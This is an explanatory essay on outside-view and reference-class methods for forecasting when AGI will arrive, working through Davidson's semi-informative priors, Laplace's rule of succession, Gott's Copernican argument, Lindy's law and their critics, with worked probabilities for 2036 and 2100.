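# Outside-view priors and reference classes for when AGI arrives

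## What it means to forecast AGI from the outside

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do the whole range of human mental work. Researchers have openly pursued it since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a field. Most forecasters start from what current systems can do, how fast they improve, and what they still lack. Others deliberately leave that out. They estimate the probability that AGI arrives by a given year from how long people have been trying to build it, how long other ambitious goals took, how the world economy has grown over the centuries, or how long evolution needed to produce intelligent animals.

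That probability is only as clear as the definition of AGI behind it. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), defines AGI as software that matches any human at virtually every cognitive task and costs no more than paying a person to do the work. Either a single program or a collection of narrower ones working together may qualify, but a system that does a clerk's job at ten times the clerk's salary does not. Other definitions give different dates. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent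 Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that he had not defined the term and that no generally accepted test exists. Davidson's definition applies from here on, unless a source uses a different one.

### The inside view and the outside view

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand. The name comes from work on a textbook that nobody used, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s, Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. He assembled a team of teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. After a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately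 how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

Next he asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onward. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. The others, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. When asked, he ranked the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm.

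Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called these two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. People taking the inside view forecast from the particulars, such as the plan, the chapters already written and the speed so far, while those taking the outside view look at how similar cases turned out. Fox had the information for both, but his written estimate had still agreed with everyone else's. He had never connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for his own.

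Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department, explain why the inside view tends to underestimate how long projects take. They divide a forecaster's information into two kinds. What a publisher knows about a new novel's author, style and plot is singular information, while what the publisher knows about the sales of novels in general is distributional. People rely on singular information even when it is scant and unreliable, which leads planners to underestimate delays. A building is finished on time only if the deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Planners dismiss each possible mishap because it is unlikely, but if there are ten independent mishaps, each with a 7% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%. A forecaster who looks up how late earlier buildings were accounts for these risks without having to list them. Kahneman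 and Dan Lovallo later applied the argument to management in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argue that decision makers are too optimistic because they treat their problems as unique and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

The set of past cases is the *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred within it. Fox's reference class was the other curriculum teams, and his base rate was 40% failure, with the rest taking seven to ten more years. The textbook chapter *The outside view* describes the simplest version of the method, in which the forecaster predicts the average of the class. Planners have used this kind of forecast for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. A forecaster who knows something about the specific case can adjust the prediction. In Kahneman's example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New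 York starts from the average for women in the city and raises the guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. The size of the adjustment should depend on how well such details have predicted outcomes before. Kahneman and Tversky argue that if a publisher's impressions of manuscripts have never been related to sales, the publisher should forecast average sales for every book.

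The textbook story illustrates the outside view well but is poor evidence for it. Kahneman calls the match between Fox's figures and the eventual eight years a fluke. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class (choosing one is hard) shows roughly where the answer lies. In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky write that some prediction problems are essentially unique, with little or no distributional information available, and one of their examples is the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Predicting when AGI will arrive looks like the same sort of problem, since there are no earlier arrivals to average.

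When cases are too different to compare directly, forecasters can ask a different question about them. The costs of developing two very different products are hard to compare, for example, but the percentages by which the projects went over budget may be comparable. Forecasters of AGI similarly ask how long research fields take to reach their most ambitious aims. They can consult a historical record on that question, though people can reasonably disagree about which aims belong in it.

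### Priors, updates and unfinished cases

A *prior* is a probability distribution that someone holds before considering some body of evidence. Base rates describe a class of similar cases and are often used to set a prior, but any distribution held before considering the evidence is a prior, whatever it is based on. Davidson notes that his prior over AGI arrival dates is technically also a posterior, meaning a distribution updated on evidence, because it already reflects the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. It is still a prior with respect to the evidence he has not yet considered.

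Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Fox's figures, 60% of curriculum teams like Kahneman's finish, so the prior odds of finishing are 3:2. Suppose (these numbers are made up) that 80% of the teams that finish have drafted two chapters after a year, compared with 40% of the teams that give up. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so for a team with two chapters after a year, the odds of finishing rise from 3:2 to 3:1, and the probability rises from 60% to 75%. If 80% of both groups had two chapters by then, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 60%.

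Each year without success is evidence that a goal is hard, because such a year is more likely if the goal is hard than if it is easy. This evidence is strong if an easy goal would probably have been reached that year, and very weak if success was unlikely either way.

Forecasts of this kind often use a *hazard rate*: the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose 100 teams are at the one-year mark, and Fox's 60 finishers complete their books at an even pace, 20 in the eighth year from then, 20 in the ninth and 20 in the tenth. For the first seven years the hazard rate is zero. In the eighth it is 20 out of 100, or 20%. In the ninth it is 20 out of the 80 teams still without a book, or 25%, and in the tenth it is 20 out of 60, or 33%. After that it is zero, because only the 40 teams that never finish are left. So a long wait can mean that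 the event is more likely in the next year, as it does at the start of year ten, or that it will never happen, as it does at the start of year eleven. Nobody has figures like these for AGI, so forecasters have to decide what to use instead.

A *censored case* is one that is still running when a researcher collects the data, so only its minimum duration is known. Kahneman's team was a censored case on the day he questioned Fox, because it had been working for a year and had not finished its book. AGI is also a censored case. Slow projects are the most likely to be unfinished on any given day, so a researcher who drops censored cases will underestimate how long projects in the class take.

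### What someone isolated since 1956 could know

Imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, at the founding of the field. Once a year a message arrives with the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researcher-years and the amount of computation, and with one further fact: no AGI yet. What probability should this person give to AGI by 2036? That is the question Davidson sets out to answer, with 2021 as the present. (He picked 2036 so that readers could compare his answer with an estimate that Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published the report, had given in 2016 for the following 20 years.)

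By 2026 the message would leave out a great deal. For example, the recluse would not hear that OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for its model GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems (one of the results AGI Society lists). Davidson specifies what the recluse may and may not use, often allowing some information about a topic and excluding the rest.

| Topic | Admitted | Excluded |
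|---|---|---|
| AI research | A serious academic field has aimed at AGI since 1956 and has not built it | The field's achievements and methods, including extrapolations of progress and comparisons of AI systems with people |
| Effort | Years spent and researchers at work, with projections | Estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come |
| Computation | How much developers have used, with projections | How much AGI would require |
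| Expert opinion | Most relevant experts think AGI feasible in principle | When AI researchers expect AGI |
| Wider knowledge | The record of science and technology over the last few centuries; AGI is an ambitious goal that would probably have a massive effect on society | Analogies between AI architectures and the brain; claims about physical limits; theorems of computer science |

Davidson admits some common-sense judgments as well. It would be unreasonable, he thinks, to hold that AGI is ten times as likely to arrive in 2050–60 as in 2060–70. He also thinks the chance of success in the 501st year, after 500 years of failure, should be lower than in the 51st, after 50. (The curriculum teams break a rule of that kind, since their hazard rate climbs for three years. Davidson's method is not meant for them: he reserves it for projects without a set of close analogues that all took about the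 same time.)

Everything in the right-hand column belongs to the inside view. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague. Cotra assumed that training computation is the main bottleneck and estimated how much of it a transformative model would need. Davidson calls the considerations he allows "outside view", though he says this slightly stretches the term.

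The separation is incomplete. Davidson has to tell the recluse that AI became a lasting field with AGI still among its central aims, which was uncertain in 1956. Some variants of his calculation also estimate how much computation AGI might take from the amount a brain performs in a lifetime, or the amount all our ancestors' brains performed over the course of evolution, though his own list seems to forbid that. Money and people flow into a field when its results look promising, so the recluse could also guess a fair amount about the results from yearly figures showing that spending on computation is soaring.

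Davidson sets aside what may be the best available evidence only temporarily. He wants a starting point that people can examine on its own before they ask whether the remaining evidence pushes the probability up, down or in no clear direction. Two forecasters who work in that order can find out whether they disagree about how hard such goals usually are, or about what recent AI systems show. They also avoid counting evidence twice, as someone would by updating on the latest model when their prior already reflects it. The final reason is psychological. Few subjects involve their forecasters as intensely as AGI, and Kahneman and Tversky observed in 1977 that intense involvement in a case, or detailed knowledge of it, can hide the relevance of the wider record.

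Forming a prior as a separate step is not always useful. Davidson notes that a prior over iPhone release dates is useless if Apple has already announced the next one. The number of transistors on a chip has risen at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster can predict when it will reach a given level better by dividing the remaining distance by the rate of progress. Whether anyone can measure the remaining distance to AGI is an inside-view question, and the more confident a forecaster is of the answer, the less weight the prior should get.

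The recluse counts each calendar year after 1956 as one *trial*, a unit of effort that might have produced AGI. Davidson counted 64 failed trials by the end of 2020. The count reaches 70 at the end of 2026, with 10 years left until the end of 2036 and 74 until the end of 2100. This count depends on the definition of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023, as Musser recounts, that the large language models of the time were already AGI. Anyone who agrees should count 2023, the 67th year, as a success and stop there. Under Davidson's stricter definition, which requires AGI to perform virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost, all 70 years count as failures.

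## Laplace's rule of succession applied to AGI

One old way to turn a count of 70 failed years into a probability is the *rule of succession*, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last n days, and asked how confident this person should be that it will rise tomorrow. Three sunrises are too few to make a fourth certain, even though the sun has risen on 100% of the days observed. Laplace's answer was (n + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 80% after three sunrises and approaches 100% as n grows, without ever reaching it. For AGI, the unbroken run is one of failures, and the rule estimates how likely that run is to end.

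### Where the formula comes from

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance p of success, and that nobody knows what p is. To represent this ignorance he used a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any particular p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all the possible values gives:

chance of n failures in a row = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

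By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next trial fails, given that the first n did. It is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves:

chance of success on the next trial, after n failures = 1/(n + 2)

This estimate falls with every failure even though p never changes, because a long run of failures is evidence that p is small. If p were 1%, the chance of 70 failures in a row would be about 49%. If p were 10%, it would be 0.06%. So 70 failures raise the odds of the 1% hypothesis relative to the 10% hypothesis by a factor of nearly 800.

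The formula can also be understood without integrals, as adding two *virtual observations*, one success and one failure, before the first real trial. The chance of success on the next trial is then the share of successes among all observations, virtual and real. After 70 failed years, one of the 72 observations is a success, so the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. (Davidson believes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was the first to describe the rule this way.) Most of the evidence in Laplace's own example is real, but for AGI the only success is virtual, and without it the estimate would be zero.

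### From 20% to 12%

To get the chance of AGI within ten years, multiply the chances that each year fails, updating after each failure:

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 71/81 as the chance that all ten years pass without AGI. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 10/81, or 12%. In general, after n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

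Davidson's 2021 calculation used 64 failures and a window of 16 years, which gives 16/81, or 20%. (His printed product runs to 81/82, one factor too many for 16 years, but the rounded answer is the same.) Most of the drop since then comes from the shorter window. A ten-year window would have given him 10/75, or 13%, so the six further failures have lowered the forecast by about one percentage point.

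The rule gives a 74/145, or 51%, chance of AGI by the end of 2100. The chance reaches one half in 2097, after another 71 years, which is about as long as the field has already existed. Lindy's law would imply a similar wait.

The assumption that p is constant looks odd for a field whose researchers build on each other's work. One commenter on Epoch AI's explainer accepted independent trials for a short run of attempts at an invention, such as Edison's, but thought a constant p was not at all reasonable over the whole history of attempts at it. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, though he doubts that his results depend heavily on it. His own objections to Laplace's rule concern what it implies about the early years of AI research.

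### Even odds in the first year

Before any trial has taken place, n is 0 and the rule gives 1/2. Someone applying it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within one year and 10/11, or 91%, within ten years.

These figures are far too high. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew that in 1956. A uniform prior leaves this knowledge out, since it treats "we build AGI this year" and "we do not build AGI this year" alike. Laplace knew that his rule suited only people with no other relevant knowledge. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would have much better grounds for expecting it to rise tomorrow.

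Seventy years of failure have reduced the rule's initial overestimate of the chance of AGI, but Davidson argues that some of it remains, because those failures are still the only reason for doubt that the rule takes into account. Someone who also thought at the outset that AGI looked hard would have started with a lower probability, and would still have a lower one today.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended the rule in the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers were wildly optimistic. Their proposal suggested that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Davidson was not sure that even they would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year,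 and thought they would have been wrong if they had. He had listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress, and the average time to reach the milestone was still more than 50 years, even though the list left out the many projects that failed. He accepted their optimism as some reason to start with a higher probability than he otherwise would.

Sempere's better objection was that people may call AGI "highly ambitious" only because 65 years of work have not produced it. If so, anyone who lowers the starting probability because AGI is ambitious, and then lowers it again for each failed year, is counting the same failures twice. Davidson replied that the description would have fitted in 1956, since AGI would make it possible to automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his starting probabilities too low. Anyone choosing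 a starting probability today risks the same bias.

Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a short entry on a personal wiki, defends the rule in a different way. It argues that someone estimating how long a building will stand should use what is known about other buildings, but a person who had never seen a building could not be blamed for a naive guess. That seems right, but it doesn't help much with AGI, because people in 1956 had seen plenty of difficult research even though none of them had seen AGI.

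### Years, months or days

Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long the trial lasts. The forecast therefore depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year a more natural unit than a month. If a trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials, and the chance of AGI in that decade is 5/6, or 83%. With one-year trials it is 91%, and with one-month trials it is 120/121, or 99%.

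Sempere replied that the unit stops mattering after a while. He supposed that AGI had not arrived by 2028 and worked out its chance by 2036, getting 10.4% when he counted in years and 10.2% when he counted in days. The forecast from the end of 2026 behaves in the same way:

| Length of one trial | Failures so far | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2026, as seen from 1956 |
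|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 35 | 83% | 12.2% | 1 in 36 |
| One year | 70 | 91% | 12.3% | 1 in 71 |
| One month | 840 | 99% | 12.5% | 1 in 841 |

Davidson agreed, but added that the unit stops mattering only after so much time has passed that the rule implies AGI should almost certainly have arrived already. The last column illustrates this. The three versions now give similar probabilities for the next ten years, but all of them made 70 years without AGI very unlikely, and they still differ on how unlikely.

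That disagreement matters to anyone who is not fully committed to the rule. In Davidson's example, someone starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and an 80% belief in Laplace's rule. If AGI is impossible, 70 years of failure are certain, while the rule with one-year trials gives them a 1 in 71 chance. By Bayes' rule, this person should now be about 95% sure that AGI is impossible and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at under 1%. With monthly trials, the belief in impossibility would be above 99%. A starting assumption that is far too optimistic can therefore produce an extremely pessimistic forecast, because the evidence nearly rules out the only hypothesis on which AGI is possible.

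Sempere also thought the rule's 10% was close enough to Davidson's central estimate of 8%, but the two figures had different starting points. Davidson's 8% assumed only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. On Sempere's assumption that it had not arrived by 2028, Davidson's estimate fell to about 4%, less than half the rule's figure.

### The Jeffreys and Haldane priors

Laplace's uniform prior is one of several that statisticians call uninformative. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, on the idea that many events are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. It amounts to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. Because these are fewer virtual observations than Laplace's, real evidence outweighs them faster, and after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 0.5/(n + 1). The Haldane prior has no virtual observations,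 so its estimate is the observed frequency, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using.

| Prior | Virtual successes and failures | First year | First ten years | By 2036, after 70 failures | By 2100, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 and 1 | 50% | 91% | 12% | 51% |
| Jeffreys | ½ and ½ | 50% | 82% | 6% | 30% |
| Haldane | 0 and 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

All three start at 50%, since each treats success and failure symmetrically. With the Haldane prior, a single failed year is enough to conclude that AGI will never come. (Strictly speaking, the Haldane prior is *improper*, meaning that its total probability is infinite, and it stays improper until there has been at least one success and one failure. The figures in its row are what the calculation approaches as the number of virtual observations shrinks to nothing.)

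The Jeffreys prior does not have this defect, and its forecast for 2036 is about half of Laplace's. More failures will not close the gap, because after a long run of failures the chance of success on the next trial is roughly the number of virtual successes divided by the number of failures, and the Jeffreys prior assumes half a virtual success where Laplace's rule assumes one. Ignorance about p is not enough to choose between the two, and neither are the data without a real success.

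### A version that does not depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, set out to remove the dependence on the time unit. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without recording an earthquake and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They get different answers from the same data because they began with different priors. Before looking at the record, Ada gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, and Byron gave it 1/11.

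The remedy is to stop dividing time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil suppose that events arrive at random at some unknown average rate, and they look for a prior over this rate that stays the same whether one measures it per year or per day. Only one kind of prior does, with a density proportional to 1/rate. After S events in T years, it gives:

chance of no event in the next t years = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

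For something that has never happened, S is 0 and the formula gives a 100% chance that it will not happen in the next t years, however large t is. This is the Haldane problem again. Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to add one virtual success, so that the formula for an event never yet observed becomes:

chance of no event in the next t years = (1 + t/T)^(−1) = T/(T + t)

They reach the same result in two other ways. The first, which they credit to Eric Neyman, applies Laplace's rule to shorter and shorter trials and takes the limit. Ada's 2/3 and Byron's 52% approach 1/2, which the formula gives when t equals T. The second uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers the computer programs that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. Here the programs print some number of zeros and then ones forever. This derivation assumes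 that a one will eventually appear, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that AGI is possible.

For AGI by the end of 2036, T is 70 and t is 10, so the chance of no AGI is 70/80 and the chance of AGI is 12.5%. For the end of 2100, t is 74, so the chance of AGI is 74/144, or 51%. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives almost the same results.

The new formula still gives high probabilities of early success. After one year of failure, it gives a 91% chance of success within the next ten years, and after one month of failure, it gives 99%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual success makes the rule as aggressive as Laplace's. They advise against using it when the forecast period is much longer than the record, and say it gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, unless the record is long enough to outweigh them. Whether 70 years is long enough depends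 on how hard AGI should have looked at the start. For cases like this, they recommend a prior based on background information, such as Davidson's, which replaces the 50% chance of success on the first trial with a much lower one.

The formula T/(T + t) also describes a Pareto distribution, in which very long waits remain fairly likely. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already used Laplace's rule as one of their arguments for a Pareto distribution. However, they were predicting when researchers will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires, according to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They compare this point to AI starting to taxi to the runway, with takeoff coming later. They concluded that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the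 same median, because it makes an early arrival more likely.

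## Predicting the wait from the time already elapsed

The formula that Sevilla and Erdil reached by refining Laplace's rule can also be derived without trials or success rates. J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, thought of this derivation at the Berlin Wall in 1969 and published it in *Nature* in 1993. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. Gott was travelling around Europe and saw the Wall because it happened to be there, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its existence. That gave him a 50% chance of having arrived in the middle two quarters of that existence. If he was at the beginning of that middle half, the Wall would last another three times its present age, and if he was at the end, another third. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came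 down 20 years later.

Gott assumes that an observer should not expect to have turned up at a special time. He calls this the Copernican principle, after Copernicus's denial that the Earth has a special place in the universe.

### From age to remaining life

Suppose something has lasted a years so far and will last T years in all. If now is a random moment in its life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The thing will end within the next t years if T is at most a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). So:

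chance of ending within the next t years = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

At the end of 2026, people have worked on AI for 70 years without producing AGI. Setting a to 70 gives a 25% chance that this period ends within about 23 years, a 50% chance within 70 years, and a 75% chance within 210. Gott prefers 95% intervals, which put the remaining time between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times that age. For AGI, the interval runs from late 2028 to 4756.

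Gott's rule gives a 12.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, the same as Sevilla and Erdil's continuous version of Laplace's rule, because both formulas describe the same Pareto distribution. The hazard rate under Gott's rule is one divided by the number of years already elapsed, so it is now 1/70 a year, compared with 1/72 under Laplace's rule with yearly trials.

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of a success, while Gott's argument estimates when a period will end for any reason. The period of AI research without AGI would also end if researchers gave up or a war destroyed the field, so under Gott's argument the 12.5% includes the chance of those outcomes.

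### Why an unknown hazard rate produces Lindy's law

Gott's rule is one form of Lindy's law, the idea that something of unknown lifespan should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers and a deli called Lindy's. Nassim Taleb, who made it popular, wrote that a book in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and took this as a sign that the book is robust.

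Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that nothing needs to become more robust for the law to hold. If an object has a constant hazard rate and everyone knows what it is, its age is irrelevant. An atom with a known half-life is as likely to decay in the next minute whether it is a second old or a century old. Now suppose that the rate is constant but unknown, and could equally well be anything from zero up to some maximum K. Averaging over the possible rates gives:

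chance of surviving to age t = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

Once Kt is large, this is almost exactly 1/(Kt). The chance that something of age a survives another t years is then 1/(K(a + t)) divided by 1/(Ka), or a/(a + t), which is Gott's rule. As with Laplace's rule, survival is merely evidence against the high rates. This derivation suits AGI better than Gott's because it doesn't assume that anyone arrived at a random moment.

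Ord also lets the hazard rate grow as a power of time, with an unknown multiplier. Older things still have longer expected futures, but the forecast changes. For a field that builds on its own results, a hazard rate that rises in proportion to the time spent is at least as believable as a constant one. If the rate for AGI has risen this way, the chance of no AGI falls with the inverse square of elapsed time. After 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 1 − (70/80)², or 23%, and it reaches one half after another 29 years, instead of the 70 implied by a constant rate.

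Lindy's law fails in three situations that Ord describes:

- The hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does in human old age.
- The observer is certain that the rate is above some minimum. Someone who is sure that AGI has at least a 1% chance of arriving each year can never put the even-odds date more than 69 years away, however long the failures go on.
- The observer already knows how long things of this kind last. After millions of recorded human lifespans, one more person's age adds almost nothing to what we know about mortality.

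Lindy's law also has two contradictory versions. In one, the median remaining life equals the present age, which gives Gott's rule. The mean wait under this rule is infinite, because extremely long waits are likely enough to dominate the average. In the other version, the mean remaining life equals the present age, and the chance of surviving falls with the inverse square of time. Saying that a thing will last as long again "on average" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies the median or the mean.

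### Caves's objection

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, thinks Gott's argument fails once the observer knows the Wall's age. Someone who comes across the Wall without knowing when it was built can reasonably assume they are equally likely to be at any point in its life. But Gott knew that it had gone up in 1961, so seeing it in year eight told him only that it would last more than eight years. He should have ruled out every shorter lifespan and left the relative probabilities of the longer ones unchanged. Those probabilities must come from what he already believed about walls and governments.

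Gott's rule does follow if the prior probability of a total lifespan T is proportional to 1/T². The chance of lasting beyond any given age is then proportional to one divided by that age, and dividing the chance of lasting beyond a + t by the chance of lasting beyond a gives a/(a + t) again. This prior is *scale-free*, meaning that it has no typical lifespan built in. Caves concludes that the rule is the best bet when one can't identify a time scale, but that one can identify a time scale for most things.

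(Gott also uses a Bayesian derivation, which he adopted from P. Buch, a critic of his article. It starts from a prior proportional to 1/T and multiplies by a further 1/T, because any particular age is a smaller part of a longer life. Ord presents this as a remarkable argument, while Caves says it is simply wrong, since survival to a given age only rules out shorter lives. Both derivations lead to the same 1/T² and so to the same forecasts.)

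The rule can give bad predictions when we already know how long similar things last. If a new building has stood for a month, the rule gives it an even chance of collapsing within another month and less than a 1% chance of standing ten years from now. We know from other buildings that they usually last for decades, and the single month barely changes that expectation. Similarly, in one of Caves's examples, the rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150.

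Caves also tried to get Gott to bet. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. For each one, he offered Gott $1,000 at two to one that it would not live to twice its age. Gott replied that he didn't bet, and that his rule applied to a dog drawn at random from the whole list. A sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), reports that all six had died.

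Waiting for a baseball title is closer to waiting for AGI, since in both cases people have been trying and failing for a known number of years. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves points out that if each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year, the figure would be 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One win is little evidence that Caves's estimate was better, but his estimate takes into account the number of clubs, which Gott's rule ignores, and AGI forecasters have to ask whether they know anything comparable.

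Gott tested the rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his article appeared. By 2016, Ord reports, 42 had closed, all within their 95% intervals. Of the 313 world leaders in power when the article appeared, 94% left office within theirs. Caves is unimpressed because the intervals are enormous. For example, the rule predicted that *Cats* would run for between 100 more days and 415 more years.

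Ord explains how a rule can pass such tests and still be a poor guide. If someone guessed every person's remaining lifespan once in each year of their life, and always guessed their current age, half of the guesses would be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of deaths. But the guesses would be far too low for toddlers and far too high for people in their eighties, and anyone who knew the person's age could see which way the error went. We likewise know that the wait for AGI has lasted 70 years, so we can't treat it as a random draw from waits of unknown age.

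The rule therefore depends on the claim that we know no relevant time scale. Davidson thinks we do know one, because people should have expected AGI to be hard before anyone started. Under a scale-free rule, AGI is as likely to arrive in the second year, after one year of failure, as in the second 30 years, after 30 years of failure, and he finds that unreasonable. He accepts the rule only once a project has taken far longer than people should have expected at the outset. Someone can therefore use it today if they think AGI should have looked like a 20-year project in 1956, but not if they think it should have looked like a project of several centuries.

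### Counting observers instead of years

Gott's argument assumes that we are equally likely to be asking the question in any year. But far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a researcher picked at random from the field's whole history probably works late in that history. A variant of the argument therefore samples people, or the work they do, rather than years.

The derivation is the same as before, with the amount of work so far in place of the age. There is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the total doubles. If the total doubles every D years, then:

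chance of AGI within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/D)

Davidson cites an index in which the number of peer-reviewed AI papers published each year rose from 10,319 to 88,429 over two decades, or 11.4% annually. If the total amount of work grows at that rate, it doubles every 6.4 years. The variant then gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 66% chance by the end of 2036, more than five times the chance calculated from calendar years.

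Under Gott's original rule, each year without AGI lengthens the wait until the even-odds date, but in this variant the wait stays at 6.4 years for as long as the growth continues. Someone using the variant therefore learns nothing from AGI's failure to arrive. A forecaster making the calculation at the end of 2010 with the same growth rate would have put the even-odds date in 2017. The failures since then don't refute the variant, because it would have given about an 18% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026.

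The main difficulty is deciding whom to count. Most people who wonder about AGI are not AI researchers, so it isn't clear why they should treat themselves as random members of that group. Counting everyone who has ever wondered when AGI will arrive moves the predicted date closer, because that group has probably grown faster than the number of researchers. Counting everyone alive in each year since 1956 moves the date most of the way back to Gott's estimate, because the world's population has grown much more slowly than AI research. The argument gives no reason to prefer one group, and the resulting forecasts differ by decades.

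Caves's objection applies here too. A person who can look up how many AI papers exist knows their own position in the sequence, just as Gott knew the age of the Wall. Exponential growth in research also has to stop even if nobody builds AGI, because the field will run out of money or recruits, so an argument that the growth will end soon is only partly an argument that AGI will arrive soon.

These objections do not rule out the idea that the amount of work done may measure elapsed effort better than time does. That idea is a claim about how research produces results, and one can defend it without pretending to be a randomly chosen researcher.

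### Should anyone expect to live at a special time?

The writer Freddie deBoer has used a similar principle to argue that we should not expect a singularity or an apocalypse in our lifetimes. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his argument. DeBoer supposes that the human species will last at least 300,000 years. A 100-year life is 0.033% of 300,000 years (deBoer wrote 0.33%, which Alexander corrected). DeBoer thinks it is a very bad assumption that the most important period in history falls within our lifetimes, especially since people like to think that their own times matter.

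Alexander replies that the answer depends on how the events are distributed. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over calendar time, so deBoer's calculation is right for them. Great playwrights are spread over people, and about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive today. Inventions depend on technological and economic progress, which has been concentrated in recent times. About 20% of all progress so far has happened since deBoer was born if progress is measured by the logarithm of world output, and about 15% if it is measured by productivity.

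From this Alexander estimates a 15% chance that the greatest single advance in history so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. He then uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two such changes have happened, so he doubles the figure to about 30% (two independent chances of 15% give 28%). As a check, he notes that the industrial revolution began only three or four lifetimes ago.

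The 30% is rough, because it assumes that a lifetime starting now will contain about as much progress as deBoer's has, and it rests on two past cases. It also concerns Hanson's kind of singularity, which may or may not coincide with AGI. But it answers deBoer's claim that such an event would be absurdly improbable. He got his tiny percentage by treating a technological revolution like an asteroid strike, no more likely in the 20th century than in the Stone Age.

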